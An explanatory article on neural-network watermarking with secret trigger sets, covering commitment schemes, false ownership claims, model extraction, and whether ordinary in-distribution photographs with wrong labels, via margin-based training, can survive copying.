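# Must the secret queries that watermark a model be unusual? In-distribution trigger sets and their limits

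## How secret queries can show who owns a model

Model watermarking is a technique for recognising copies of a neural network. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which its makers adjust by training it on examples. Training a good network takes a lot of data, computing and expertise, but copying it is easy. A watermark lets the owner identify a stolen model and can support a legal claim, as Boenisch explains in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020), but it does not prevent copying.

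In the typical case, a thief has set up an online service that does what the owner's service does, and the owner believes it runs a copy of their model. The owner can send inputs to the service and read its answers (black-box access) but cannot inspect the weights (white-box access). As Lee, Song and colleagues note in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a thief will not open the model to inspection short of litigation. The owner therefore cannot rely on the oldest kind of network watermark, a string of bits written into the weights, and has to find evidence in the service's answers.

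The owner trains the network in advance to give chosen answers to a small set of secret queries. If a suspect model later gives the same answers to those queries, it is probably a copy. The secret queries are called triggers, the chosen answers are their target answers, and together they form the trigger set. The owner's watermarked network is the source model. A model's trigger accuracy is the share of triggers to which it gives the target answer. An independent model is one built without using the source model, and a false alarm occurs when a test declares an independent model to be a copy. Language model researchers usually call a watermark that identifies the model itself a "fingerprint", though some authors, including Boenisch, reserve that word for traits that nobody planted.

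### From choosing the queries to testing a suspect

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, worked out the procedure for image classifiers, networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. They tested it on CIFAR-10, among other datasets, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, automobile and frog. They gathered 100 abstract images and assigned each a random label, so that one, for example, was labeled "automobile".

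The owner then trains the network on the photographs and the triggers together. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct or chosen ones. In the notation of Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, the loss of a watermarked network has two parts, which come to this in words:

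total loss = average loss on the task data + λ × average loss on the triggers

The number λ sets how heavily the triggers count. Adi and colleagues added two triggers to each batch of 100 photographs and found that four or eight worked less well. An owner can include the triggers from the start of training or add them to a finished network. Both methods gave perfect trigger accuracy, but triggers present from the start generally survived later changes to the network better.

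Before any dispute, the owner also has to commit publicly to the trigger set without revealing it. Otherwise, a dishonest claimant could exploit the mistakes that every classifier makes. A network that is right on 93.42% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs is wrong on about 660 of them. The claimant could run somebody else's model, pick a hundred of those photographs, and present them as secret triggers with the model's wrong answers as the targets, and the model would match all of them.

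A claimant can use a cryptographic commitment to fix the triggers in advance without revealing them. The claimant combines each trigger with a random string, computes a short digest from the two, and publishes only the digest. The digest must give readers no information about the trigger ("hiding"), and the claimant must be unable to produce a different trigger later that fits the same digest ("binding"). In the scheme of Adi and colleagues, the owner commits separately to each trigger and each target answer, publishes the commitments, and keeps the triggers, answers and random strings as a secret key. Adi and colleagues suggest putting the commitments on a time-stamped record such as a blockchain, so that nobody can invent a trigger set after seeing a model.

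In a dispute, the owner gives the secret key to a judge. The judge confirms that each target answer is wrong for its trigger, checks the triggers and answers against the published commitments, then sends the triggers to the suspect model and counts the matches. A copy doesn't have to match on every trigger, because the thief may have altered it. Adi and colleagues allow it to miss a fraction of triggers equal to the small error rate they would accept on the ordinary task, and Boenisch requires the fraction of matches to be "close to 1". Requiring fewer matches catches more altered copies but also accuses more innocent parties.

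The test also requires the owner to reveal the secret triggers. Anyone who learns them can retrain a stolen copy to answer them normally, so the basic scheme depends on an honest judge. An owner can plant several trigger sets and use a new one in each dispute, though each set takes up some of the network's capacity. Adi and colleagues also sketched a version based on zero-knowledge arguments, which prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it. Even in that version, the owner has to reveal some of the triggers to show that their labels are wrong, but this gives little away when the triggers are unrelated random pictures.

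### What a watermark has to achieve

Adi and colleagues set four requirements:

- The watermarked network must do its ordinary job about as well as an unmarked one.
- Somebody who knows the method but has not seen the model must be unable to prepare a trigger set that will pass the test on it.
- A thief who knows that the watermark exists, and how the method works, must be unable to remove it while keeping the model useful, at least for much less than the cost of training a new one.
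- Somebody who has seen only the public commitments must be unable to use them to claim the model.

They proved that a commitment scheme together with a "strong backdoor" meets all four. A backdoor is a set of inputs on which someone has trained a network to give particular wrong answers. Security researchers had studied backdoors as attacks, but here the owner uses one as a watermark. A strong backdoor must, among other things, resist removal by anyone who doesn't know the inputs. The theorem assumes that strong backdoors exist, so whether a given trigger set is one has to be tested by experiment.

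Their experiments were most convincing on the requirement that the watermark not harm the model's performance on its ordinary task. The figures below compare an unmarked network with one trained with the triggers from the start.

| Data | Classes | Task accuracy, unmarked | Task accuracy, watermarked | Trigger accuracy, unmarked | Trigger accuracy, watermarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.42% | 93.81% | 7% | 100% |
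| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 74.01% | 73.67% | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 66.64% | 66.51% | 0% | 100% |

The watermark barely affected the network's performance, and the gap in trigger accuracy between a marked and an unmarked network was nearly as large as possible.

### Stamps, noise and unrelated pictures

In the same year Jialong Zhang and colleagues at IBM proposed three other kinds of trigger. *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (2021), a patent by Gu, Huang and other members of that group, illustrates them with a classifier for cars and airplanes. The owner can stamp the word "TEST" on photographs of cars and label them "airplane", so that the network still classifies an unstamped car correctly but outputs "airplane" when the stamp is present. Random noise laid over the photograph can replace the stamp. The owner can also use pictures unrelated to the task, such as a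 handwritten "1", again labelled "airplane". The chipmaker NXP now offers developers a tool that makes stamped triggers by combining images from one class with a secret drawing.

The two groups also chose their target labels differently. According to *SoK* (2021), a comparison of watermarking schemes for image classifiers, the IBM designs give every trigger the same label, while each abstract image has its own label. With a shared label, the network can learn a rule such as "stamp means airplane" and apply it to pictures it has never seen. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on noise may memorise one particular pattern, or may answer "airplane" for any noise of the same statistical type. Abstract images with random labels offer no rule to learn, so the network has to memorise each one, and a thief who discovers some of them learns nothing about the rest.

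### Why the designers wanted unusual queries

One worry was interference with the ordinary task. If the owner labels an ordinary photograph of a cat "dog", that example contradicts thousands of others in the training data. A network trained on vehicles can learn a handwritten digit as an addition, because the digit doesn't conflict with the other examples. An experiment by Hu and colleagues gives this worry some support. When they rotated 250 photographs from a single CIFAR-10 class and trained a network to give them all the same wrong label, accuracy on the ordinary task fell from 93.83% to 82.52%. When they gave each photograph its own random label, accuracy fell by 2.28 points.

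Networks also usually contain many more weights than their task requires (they are "over-parameterised"), and the spare capacity can hold a set of arbitrary facts. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) looked for this capacity by training a very small network, with one hidden layer of 32 neurons, to recognise handwritten digits and watermarking it with a white square in the corner of the image. Ordinary digits and stamped digits activated different neurons, and the stamped ones activated fewer. In effect, the network had split into a large part for the task and a small part for the watermark.

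The remaining reason owners choose atypical queries or labels is "to prevent false alarms", as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) put it in *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking*. An innocent model is not expected to favour any particular answer to a meaningless picture. In an example from the standards body MPAI, an unmarked CIFAR-10 network labels an unrelated picture "frog" with 10% confidence, while the watermarked network labels it "truck" with 97%. Adi and colleagues assumed in their mathematics that a network's answer to an input without a correct label is random, with every label equally likely. Their unmarked CIFAR-10 network gave 7 matches in 100, close to the 10 expected from blind guessing.

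That result is weaker evidence for using odd pictures than it seems. The owner had drawn the labels at random too, and a random label will seldom match an unrelated model's answer, even if that answer is entirely predictable. An owner can choose a strange picture without choosing a strange answer, but the early designs usually combined the two.

### Taking the weights and copying the answers

A thief can take the weights themselves, by breaking into a server or with an insider's help. The copy then contains the watermark, and the thief has to remove it. The obvious way is fine-tuning, which means training the network a little further on fresh data. Adi and colleagues tried four versions of fine-tuning, and in all of them the network's accuracy on triggers present from the start of training stayed roughly the same. However, they used the last and lowest learning rate of the original training,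 which changes the weights slowly.

Later tests gave much worse results. Hu and colleagues set the threshold so that the test would wrongly flag 5% of independent models, then measured how many altered copies it caught. After fine-tuning, it caught 20% of the copies with abstract-image triggers and 5% of those with stamped logos, which is no better than flagging 5% of models at random.

The other kind of theft is extraction. The thief, who never sees the weights, sends the source model many ordinary inputs, records the answers, and trains a new network, called a surrogate model, on them. The surrogate can reproduce only what the answers reveal, so a thief who sends photographs of animals and vehicles learns nothing about how the source model responds to abstract art.

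Jia and colleagues illustrated this with a small example. A network receives two numbers, each between 0 and 1, and must output 1 when their sum is more than 1. The owner also trains it to output 1 whenever the second number is −1, which never happens in ordinary use. A thief trains a surrogate on the network's answers to ordinary pairs, and the surrogate performs the task almost perfectly. But it always outputs 0 when the second number is −1, so the watermark is gone, though the thief did nothing to remove it. The watermark was easy to add because it was separate from the ordinary task, and the surrogate could learn the task without it for the same reason.

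IBM knew of this limit early on. VentureBeat's *IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage* reported that the method could not protect against thieves who steal a model through its query interface. But few designers tested for it. Lee and colleagues reviewed eleven schemes and credit only the one by Jia and colleagues with a test against extraction.

### Ordinary inputs as triggers

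Researchers reconsidered ordinary inputs because a surrogate made by extraction has to learn how the source model treats them. A trigger is in-distribution if it is the kind of input the model handles in its ordinary task, and out-of-distribution if it is not. For an animal classifier, a photograph of a cat with the target answer "dog" is in-distribution, while a piece of abstract art is out-of-distribution. For a language model that answers everyday questions, "How long should I boil an egg?" with a peculiar target answer is in-distribution, while a line of forty random characters is out-of-distribution.

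Photographs stamped with a mark fall between in-distribution and out-of-distribution triggers, and researchers classify them differently. Jia and colleagues call the watermark in-distribution if the underlying pictures come from the task's own data, while Hu and colleagues count superimposed logos and noise as out-of-distribution. The disagreement matters when comparing results because a network can learn to respond to the mark and ignore the picture beneath it, a shortcut that isn't available when the trigger is an unaltered photograph with a wrong label.

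Kim and colleagues use unaltered triggers of this kind. Their method widens each trigger's margin, which is how far an input can change before the model's answer does. They say any trigger set will then work if it is "distinguishable from the original training set". But an ordinary photograph of a cat does not seem distinguishable from a training set full of cats. What does the condition require, and can a trigger set meet it without flagging models that were not stolen or letting a thief recognise the triggers?

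## What it means for a trigger set to be distinguishable

Kim and colleagues describe the condition in three ways. In their introduction, they first say that owners give the inputs or labels of a trigger set an "atypical distribution", and later that any trigger set will do if it is "distinguishable from the original training set". In an appendix, they say that their only constraint on the triggers is that the training set should not contain them.

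These conditions are not equivalent. Suppose an owner takes a new photograph of a cat and gives it the target answer "cat". The photograph is not in the training set, so it meets the condition in the appendix. But it is typical, and it is useless as a trigger because any decent classifier will answer "cat". If the owner changes the target answer to "dog", the label becomes atypical while the photograph stays typical. Only someone who sees both the photograph and the label can then tell this trigger from the training data.

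The condition in the appendix prevents conflicting labels during training. If a photograph stayed in the training set with the label "cat" and also served as a trigger with the label "dog", training would push the network towards two answers for the same picture. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the trigger photographs out of the ordinary training data. Excluding them makes the target answers easier to learn but does not affect how other people's models will answer.

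They also say that because the owner can use any distinguishable set, a thief will find it hard to identify the triggers. A set can be both distinguishable and hard to identify only if the owner and the thief are comparing different things.

### Four comparisons

"Distinguishable" can refer to at least four comparisons:

- **Inputs:** do the triggers look different from the inputs in the training set?
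- **Pairs:** does a trigger, taken together with its target answer, differ from the labelled examples in the training set?
- **Models:** do copies of the source model answer the triggers differently from independent models?
- **Queries:** can a thief tell the owner's test queries from those of ordinary customers?

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues chose 100 ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs at random and gave each a random label other than its true one. Each photograph has nine possible wrong labels, so there are 9<sup>100</sup> ways to mislabel the set.

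The triggers come from the same collection as the training photographs, so a person shown the photographs without their labels could only guess which were triggers. With the labels, the triggers are easy to distinguish, because anyone who knows what a frog looks like can see that "truck" is the wrong label for a photograph of one.

An independent model that classifies 93% of photographs correctly will get about seven of the hundred triggers wrong. The owner picked each target answer at random from nine wrong labels, so each mistake has a one in nine chance of matching the target, and the model will match less than one trigger on average. The unmarked networks that Kim and colleagues tested matched none, while the unmarked CIFAR-10 network of Adi and colleagues matched seven of their 100 abstract pictures. By this measure, ordinary photographs make better triggers than strange images, because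 a competent model gives each photograph a definite answer that is almost never the target.

An unaltered copy of the weights gives all 100 target answers. But when Kim and colleagues trained a source model on these triggers in the usual way, a surrogate extracted by training on that model's answers gave none of the target answers. The same trigger set could therefore expose a thief who took the weights but not one who used extraction. Inspecting the triggers is not enough to tell whether they would expose a thief, because that also depends on how the owner trained the source model and how the thief copied it. Kim and colleagues designed their margin-based training to make surrogates give the target answers too.

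A thief who runs the copied service receives the photograph of the frog but not the label "truck", and the photograph alone gives no reason for suspicion. The thief may have other clues, such as a hundred photographs arriving in a burst from one account, so spotting the queries is not quite the same problem as comparing inputs. Still, a trigger set can be distinguishable and also hard for the thief to identify, because the owner knows which label goes with each photograph and the thief receives only the photographs.

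### Why evidence depends on the comparison between models

A suspect model's answers are evidence of copying only if copies and independent models tend to answer differently. Kim and colleagues write elsewhere in their appendix that the model's response "should be distinguishable from the common models". *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, includes this in its definition of an ownership claim, which requires the source model to pass the check on every trigger and other models to fail it. Read literally, "other models" would include stolen copies, so the definition only makes sense if the phrase means independent models.

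If marked models give each answer to the triggers as often as unmarked models do, no test of those answers can tell the two groups apart. Whatever the owner counts as a match, the test's detection rate will equal its false-alarm rate. As *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (2019) notes, when unmarked networks often match the triggers, proof of ownership is "inconclusive at best".

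Usually the two groups differ to some extent, and statisticians have a measure for this called the total variation distance. Let P be the distribution of answers from copies and Q the distribution of answers from independent models. For any set of answers A, P(A) is the probability that a copy's answer falls in the set, and Q(A) is the same probability for an independent model. The total variation distance is the largest difference between P(A) and Q(A) for any choice of A. When the possible answers form a list, it is also half the sum of the differences between the individual probabilities:

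TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common.

For example, suppose an owner uses a single trigger, a photograph of a cat with the target answer "dog", and the two groups answer as follows.

| Answer | Copies | Independent models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" (the true label) | 30% | 93% | 63 points |
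| "dog" (the target answer) | 65% | 1% | 64 points |
| any other label | 5% | 6% | 1 point |

The differences add up to 128 points, and the distance is half of that, 64 points or 0.64. A test that flags every model answering "dog" as a copy catches 65% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of independent models, a gap of 64 points. A test that flags every model answering anything but "cat" catches 70% and wrongly flags 7%, a gap of 63 points.

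No test can produce a gap of more than 64 points here. Any test amounts to choosing a set of answers that will count as grounds for an accusation. The detection rate is the probability that a copy's answer falls in that set, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that an independent model's answer does. The total variation distance is by definition the largest possible difference between those two probabilities, so:

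detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV(P, Q)

Randomizing the test does not help, because that only averages over tests that already obey the limit. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives the same inequality from Le Cam's lemma, a statistical result about telling two distributions apart. The paper applies the lemma to telling machine-written text from human writing, but it holds for any two distributions. The paper also shows that a test always reaches the limit if it makes an accusation whenever the observed answers are more probable under P than under Q.

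More triggers can increase the distance. Chakraborty and colleagues show that it approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows, provided the two distributions differ at all. Suppose the owner in the example has five such triggers and accuses any model that gives at least two target answers. If the answers are independent, the test catches about 95% of copies and falsely accuses about 0.1% of independent models. Jia and colleagues calculate that 30 queries are enough to claim ownership with 95% confidence if a copy matches more than 23% of the triggers and independent models match no more often than blind guessing would.

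However, answers from the same model may not be independent. The 65% in the table could mean that each copy gives the target answer to roughly two-thirds of triggers like this one. It could also mean that 65% of copies give the target answer to every trigger, while the other 35% have lost the watermark and answer like independent models. In that case the distance cannot exceed 0.65, and a thousand triggers would distinguish copies from independent models little better than one. So an owner has to test many separately made copies, because the average could be high even if one method of theft removes the whole watermark.

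### When correct answers count as evidence

Ordinary photographs with their correct labels can't be used to show that a model was copied if they are easy to classify. A copy might match the labels on 93 out of 100, but so would an independent model of the same accuracy. Adi and colleagues exclude such triggers by requiring every target label to be wrong.

This rule is stricter than it needs to be, because a correct answer can also be evidence if independent models usually get the question wrong. *Domain Watermark* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to protect datasets instead of models. It is meant to help someone who publishes a collection of labelled images find out whether a company has trained a model on it without permission. Earlier schemes planted wrong answers in any model trained on the collection, which Guo and colleagues consider harmful because an attacker could exploit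 the errors. They wanted the model to learn correct answers to questions that other models usually get wrong.

The dataset owner first trains an image transformation that keeps the subject of a picture recognisable but changes its appearance so much that a normally trained model misclassifies it. The transformed pictures are the secret test queries, and their target answers are their true labels. The owner then alters 10% of the ordinary images, too slightly to notice, so that a model trained on them also learns to classify the transformed pictures correctly. Every label in the published dataset stays correct. The owner does not add the transformed pictures themselves because they look odd and a thief might remove them.

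On CIFAR-10, models trained on the protected dataset classified about 90% of the transformed pictures correctly, compared with 13% for other models. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection, the figures were 58% and 6%. If a single query is scored only as right or wrong, the distances are about 0.77 and 0.52. The Tiny-ImageNet distance is smaller partly because the marked model classified only 59% of ordinary pictures correctly, and it can hardly do better on difficult ones.

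Adi and colleagues' judge would reject all of these queries because their target answers are correct, yet the queries separate the two groups of models well. A wrong label is only one way to get an answer that independent models won't give.

One weakness of correct answers as evidence is that every developer tries to produce them. A rival who trains a model to handle unusual-looking pictures might do well on the secret queries without using the protected dataset. Guo and colleagues tried to prevent this by penalising changes that also helped the model with other kinds of transformed picture. They then tested models trained on data marked for a different transformation, measuring how far the probability of the true label fell when the picture was transformed. On CIFAR-10 the drop was 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 for an unmarked model. On Tiny-ImageNet it was 0.50, against 0.67 for an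 unmarked model, so training on a different transformation had helped somewhat. This was not enough to cause a false alarm, because the drop for models trained on the protected data was only 0.10. Random wrong labels avoid this problem because nobody trains a model to call a frog a truck, and independent models become even less likely to do so as they improve.

Wrong labels have a different cost, which Hu and colleagues express as a limit on information. If a service returns only a label, the information that label can carry about the watermark, once the true class is known, is at most:

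log C − (the information the label carries about the true class)

With ten equally common classes, a label can carry about 3.3 bits. If it always reveals the true class, it has no room for an independent watermark, because the network can give a photograph only one label, such as "frog" or "truck". This limit applies only to the triggers, so a network could in principle mislabel a hundred photographs and get all the others right. In practice, it is hard to stop those errors from spreading to similar pictures or disappearing when someone copies the model. Hu and colleagues address this by leaving the top answer alone and putting the watermark in the probabilities the service reports for its other leading answers.

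### When wrong labels mislead

A trigger label that contradicts the training data can still fail to distinguish a stolen model from an independent one. Jia and colleagues give the example of an owner who stamps a horizontal line near the top of handwritten 1s and trains the network to answer "7". The stamped images are absent from the training set and were originally 1s, but they look like 7s. Independent models are therefore likely to answer "7" too, and the owner would accuse people who had stolen nothing. Jia and colleagues add that such a stamp can also weaken the source model's performance.

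A judge who follows the rule of Adi and colleagues could catch this mistake, but only by looking at the stamped picture, because "7" would seem wrong based on the original digit's label. Jia and colleagues try to prevent the problem by choosing a target class that an unmarked model is unlikely to pick and calculating where to put the stamp. The owner can also adjust the stamped pictures to reduce a separate, unmarked network's confidence in the target answer.

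The same consideration applies to unaltered photographs. Kim and colleagues labelled triggers with either the wrong class that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network rated most likely or the one it rated least likely. Surrogates kept both kinds of watermark better than they kept the stamped triggers of Jia and colleagues. But an independent model that misclassifies a trigger will also tend to choose the most likely wrong label, so "dog" is a riskier target than "truck" for a photograph of a cat.

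A dishonest claimant can exploit such shared mistakes. An adversarial example is an input with small, deliberate changes that cause a model to misclassify it, and many adversarial examples made for one model also fool others. Liu and colleagues showed that a claimant can prepare a set of these, record a time-stamped commitment to it, and use it against models created afterward. The pictures look ordinary and their target answers are wrong, so they pass the judge's check, but independent models give the same wrong answers. The attack succeeded against every scheme that Liu and colleagues tested and also worked on Amazon's image-recognition service, Rekognition.

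An owner can check for this by training some models of each kind and comparing their answers. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, did so to find adversarial examples that fool a source model and its surrogates but not independent models. They trained 18 surrogates and 18 independent models, and scored each candidate input as follows:

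score = s × (1 − r)

Here s is the share of surrogates that give the target answer, and r is the share of independent models that do. An input scores 0.81 if 90% of surrogates and 10% of independent models give the target answer, and 0.09 if 90% of each group gives it.

The score differs from the total variation distance. If half the models in each group give the target answer, the input provides no evidence but still scores 0.25. The difference matters little at the minimum score of 0.95 that Lukas and colleagues required, because an input can reach it only if s exceeds r by about 95 percentage points. A larger uncertainty is whether inputs that separate these 36 models will also separate models the owner has never seen. Lukas and colleagues hypothesize that they will.

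Independent models rarely give an ordinary photograph the random wrong label chosen for it, so r starts close to zero. The photograph's score therefore depends almost entirely on s, the share of surrogates that learn the target answer.

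## Making ordinary samples work as triggers

A surrogate learns a target answer only if the thief's queries reveal something about it. Jia and colleagues use a two-input network that is small enough to show exactly how ordinary queries can reveal nothing about it.

The network has to output 1 when x₁ + x₂ is more than 1, for inputs between 0 and 1, and also whenever x₂ is −1. It has three neurons of a standard kind, which pass on their input if it is positive and output 0 otherwise. With R for that operation, the source model computes

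score = R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

and outputs 1 if the score is above 0. For ordinary inputs the third neuron simply outputs x₂ + 2, and the score reduces to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is the correct rule. When x₂ is −1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the third outputs 1. The score is then x₁, so the network answers 1, as the owner intended.

A thief who trains the same kind of network on the source model's answers to ordinary inputs gets

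score = 0.96R(x₁) + 0.54R(x₂) + 0.54R(x₂) − 1

For ordinary inputs this is 0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1, almost the same rule. But when x₂ is −1, the second and third neurons both output 0, so the score is at most −0.04 and the surrogate outputs 0. When x₂ is between 0 and 1, many different settings of those two neurons add up to the same total, so training on the thief's data doesn't favor the setting that also works at −1.

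Jia and colleagues chose weights that make the third neuron serve both the ordinary task and the watermark. The watermark still disappeared, so sharing a neuron with the task is not enough to protect it. The ordinary queries must also constrain the model's answer to the trigger.

Surrogates of larger networks sometimes keep part of the trigger response. In *T2S*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network to give one shared target answer to a set of out-of-distribution pictures. Surrogates made with ordinary photographs still gave that answer to 52% of those pictures. They presumably pick up part of the response by accident, because strange pictures pass through the same layers as ordinary ones, and an owner can hardly rely on that.

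### Why a wrong label is not enough

An ordinary photograph with a wrong label can fail as a trigger, even though the thief will query the source model with many similar photographs. The surrogate that Kim and colleagues extracted after ordinary training kept none of the target answers. Its accuracy on the ordinary task was still 90.6%, close to the source model's 93.1%.

The cause here differs from the one in the two-input network, where the thief's queries carried no information about the trigger. These queries carry plenty, but it leads the surrogate to the trigger's true label instead of the owner's. Suppose the owner has labelled one photograph of a frog "truck". The thief never sends that photograph but does send hundreds of other frogs, which the source model labels "frog". The surrogate learns what frogs look like and classifies the trigger as a frog, so the owner can't use that trigger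 as evidence of theft.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial task that has two classes of points. After ordinary training, the mislabelled point lies close to the decision boundary, the line where the network's answer changes from one class to the other. The network has learned a small exception for that point. A surrogate trained on the surrounding points learns a similar boundary without the exception.

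### Widening the exception

The margin method makes each exception larger. The owner trains the network to give the target answer to the trigger and also to every slightly altered version of it. Kim and colleagues write the loss as

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average over the triggers of [max over δ of loss(x + δ, y′)]

Here x is a trigger, y′ is its target answer, and δ is a small change to the picture. The "max" selects the change that does most damage to the target answer, within a fixed limit. Nobody can test every possible change, so the method searches for a bad one by projected gradient ascent, a technique that researchers already used to make networks resist adversarial examples. Each round of training goes as follows:

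1. Take a batch of ordinary photographs and compute the ordinary loss.
2. Take a batch of 25 triggers and start with no change to any of them.
3. For every pixel value in each trigger, work out whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss on the target answer, and move it by 1/255 in that direction. This is one brightness level on the usual scale from 0 to 255.
4. Repeat step 3 until there have been five such moves, keeping every value within 5/255 of the original.
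5. Compute the loss on the altered triggers, still with their target answers, multiply it by λ and add it to the ordinary loss.
6. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the total.

A change of five brightness levels is hard to see, but a network can be very sensitive to such changes when somebody chooses them to mislead it. The network must still label all the altered versions of the frog "truck", so it can no longer treat the photograph as an isolated point. In the artificial task, the method moved the trigger's internal representation (the numbers the network computes from a picture before it chooses a label) among those of the target class. In the frog example, the source model now processes the frog much as it processes real trucks. The thief's queries include real trucks, so a surrogate that copies how the source model processes them tends to label the frog "truck" too.

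The measured margins fit this account. A search had to change pixel values by about 6 brightness levels to flip the source model's answer to a trigger, and by 2 to 2.5 levels to flip a surrogate's. These figures are upper bounds on the margins, because a better search might find a smaller change, but they suggest that the surrogates copied part of the widened region.

Kim and colleagues also tried a more thorough extraction, in which the thief adds photographs to the training data that are slightly altered to shift the source model's answers as far as possible. Those surrogates gave 98% of the target answers, which suggests that a thief who copies the decision boundary more exactly also copies more of the watermark.

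### What the surrogates kept

Kim and colleagues' main experiment used three kinds of extraction. In the first two, the thief sees either soft labels, which give the source model's probability for every class, or hard labels, which give only its top answer. In the third, the thief sees soft labels and also knows the true label of every photograph.

| Network | Accuracy on the ordinary task | Trigger accuracy |
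|---|---|---|
| Source model | 87.8% | 100% |
| Surrogate, soft labels | 91.2% | 82% |
| Surrogate, hard labels | 91.9% | 51% |
| Surrogate, soft labels and true labels | 93.1% | 73% |

Unmarked networks gave none of the target answers, so even 51 matches in 100 are strong evidence. The hard-label figure is lower because a single label such as "truck" carries less information about the source model than a full list of probabilities. Training on true labels also helps the thief, because it pulls the surrogate back towards the correct answer. When Kim and colleagues gave true labels more weight, trigger accuracy fell further.

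The method substantially reduces the source model's accuracy on the ordinary task, to about 88%, compared with 93% for the network with the same kind of triggers and ordinary training. All three surrogates were also better classifiers than the source model, so an owner who uses the method may end up selling a worse product than the thief. The thief in these tests had the owner's training photographs, and the source model probably answered most of those correctly, so the surrogates could learn the task without learning all the errors that the widened triggers had caused.

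Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Kim and colleagues retrained the source model for 100 passes through the data at a high learning rate, as someone who stole the weights could. Accuracy on the ordinary task rose to 90.6%, and the model still gave 82% of the target answers.

Two further tests varied the thief's query data and network architecture. When the thief queried the source model with photographs of house numbers instead of CIFAR-10 pictures, the surrogate kept 72% of the target answers, though it classified only 64% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. When the thief used CIFAR-10 photographs but trained a VGG11 network instead of a ResNet-34, trigger accuracy fell to 32%, while accuracy on the ordinary task was still 86%. The second result matters more, because a thief can choose any architecture. It also means that training on the source model's responses is not enough to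 ensure that the surrogate adopts the target answers. A surrogate adopts them more readily if it generalises from examples in the same way as the source model.

Giving the thief the owner's training photographs may be one of the weaker forms of the attack against this method, although Kim and colleagues chose it because they considered it the strongest. Li, Maharana and Guo (2024), in *Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features*, split the CIFAR-10 training photographs equally between the owner and the thief. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTracer*, used a smaller network and an attack called Knockoff, which selects its queries from a large pool of images. Both groups found that surrogates kept much less of the watermark.

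| Test of the margin method on CIFAR-10 | Source of the thief's photographs | Trigger accuracy, soft labels | Trigger accuracy, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | the owner's training photographs | 82% | 51% |
| Li and colleagues | photographs from the same collection that the owner had not used | 46% | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues | a large pool of images | 22% | 18% |

The tests also differ in that an unmarked network already matched 10% of the triggers in Yang and colleagues' experiment, while Kim and colleagues' unmarked networks matched none. The two versions of the method were therefore probably not identical. But the results of both repetitions point in the same direction, and a thief is more likely to have photographs of the same general kind than to have the owner's private training set.

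The gap was wider on harder tasks. With soft labels, Kim and colleagues' surrogates kept 71% of the target answers on CIFAR-100, while Li and colleagues' kept 11%. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues' surrogates kept 9%. Yang and colleagues found that the method lowered their CIFAR-100 network's accuracy from 51.6% to 41.2%.

### What "any" trigger set costs

Kim and colleagues base their claim that any distinguishable set will do on variations of their main experiment. They drew several sets of random wrong labels and got consistent results. The source model also learned the most likely and least likely wrong labels perfectly, and both kinds survived extraction better than stamped triggers. So, at least in their tests, the choice of wrong label for ordinary photographs did not determine whether the method worked.

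The number of triggers is limited in practice, because sets of 25 to 100 left the source model's accuracy high but larger sets reduced it. Widening the margin also reduces accuracy. When Kim and colleagues increased the search from one step to eight, and widened the permitted change to match, surrogates kept more target answers but the source model got worse at its ordinary task. Even at eight steps, some triggers did not survive, because the source model could not give every one of them a wide enough margin. Raising λ from 0.25 to 4 had the same two effects, though the results were less predictable at the highest values. They conclude that "the trade-off is inevitable" because the triggers contradict the training data.

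The strongest test of "any" used blended pictures. Each trigger was the average of two or five photographs, and its target was a random label that was wrong for all of them. For example, the average of a frog photograph and a truck photograph might have the target label "cat".

| Network | Two photographs per trigger: task accuracy | Trigger accuracy | Five photographs per trigger: task accuracy | Trigger accuracy |
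|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 79% | 100% | 45% | 100% |
| Surrogate, CIFAR-10 queries | 80% | 67% | 44% | 83% |
| Surrogate, CIFAR-100 queries | 75% | 89% | 40% | 85% |
| Surrogate, with true labels | 90% | 42% | 90% | 10% |

The blends worked as a watermark, since the source model learned all of them and surrogates made by plain extraction kept at least two-thirds. But the second source model misclassified more than half of ordinary photographs, which made it useless as a product. A blend has features of several classes, so training the network to give a wrong answer to everything near it interferes with all of those classes. Another problem, shown in the last row, is that the thief used true labels to turn a source model that was right 45% of the time into a surrogate that was right 90% of the time and had lost most of the watermark.

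The margin method can therefore make a network learn almost any set of answers, but the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the set. Accuracy falls by about 5 points with ordinary photographs, about 14 with blends of two, and about 48 with blends of five.

Li and colleagues took the opposite approach and chose the triggers carefully, using photographs that have features of more than one class, which they call multi-view data. Their example is a horse with a dog's colouring. If the owner labels it "dog", the network can learn the label by relying more on colour. The thief's queries will include real dogs of that colour, and the surrogate learns from the source model's answers to rely on colour too. It then classifies the horse as a dog for the same reason as the source model.

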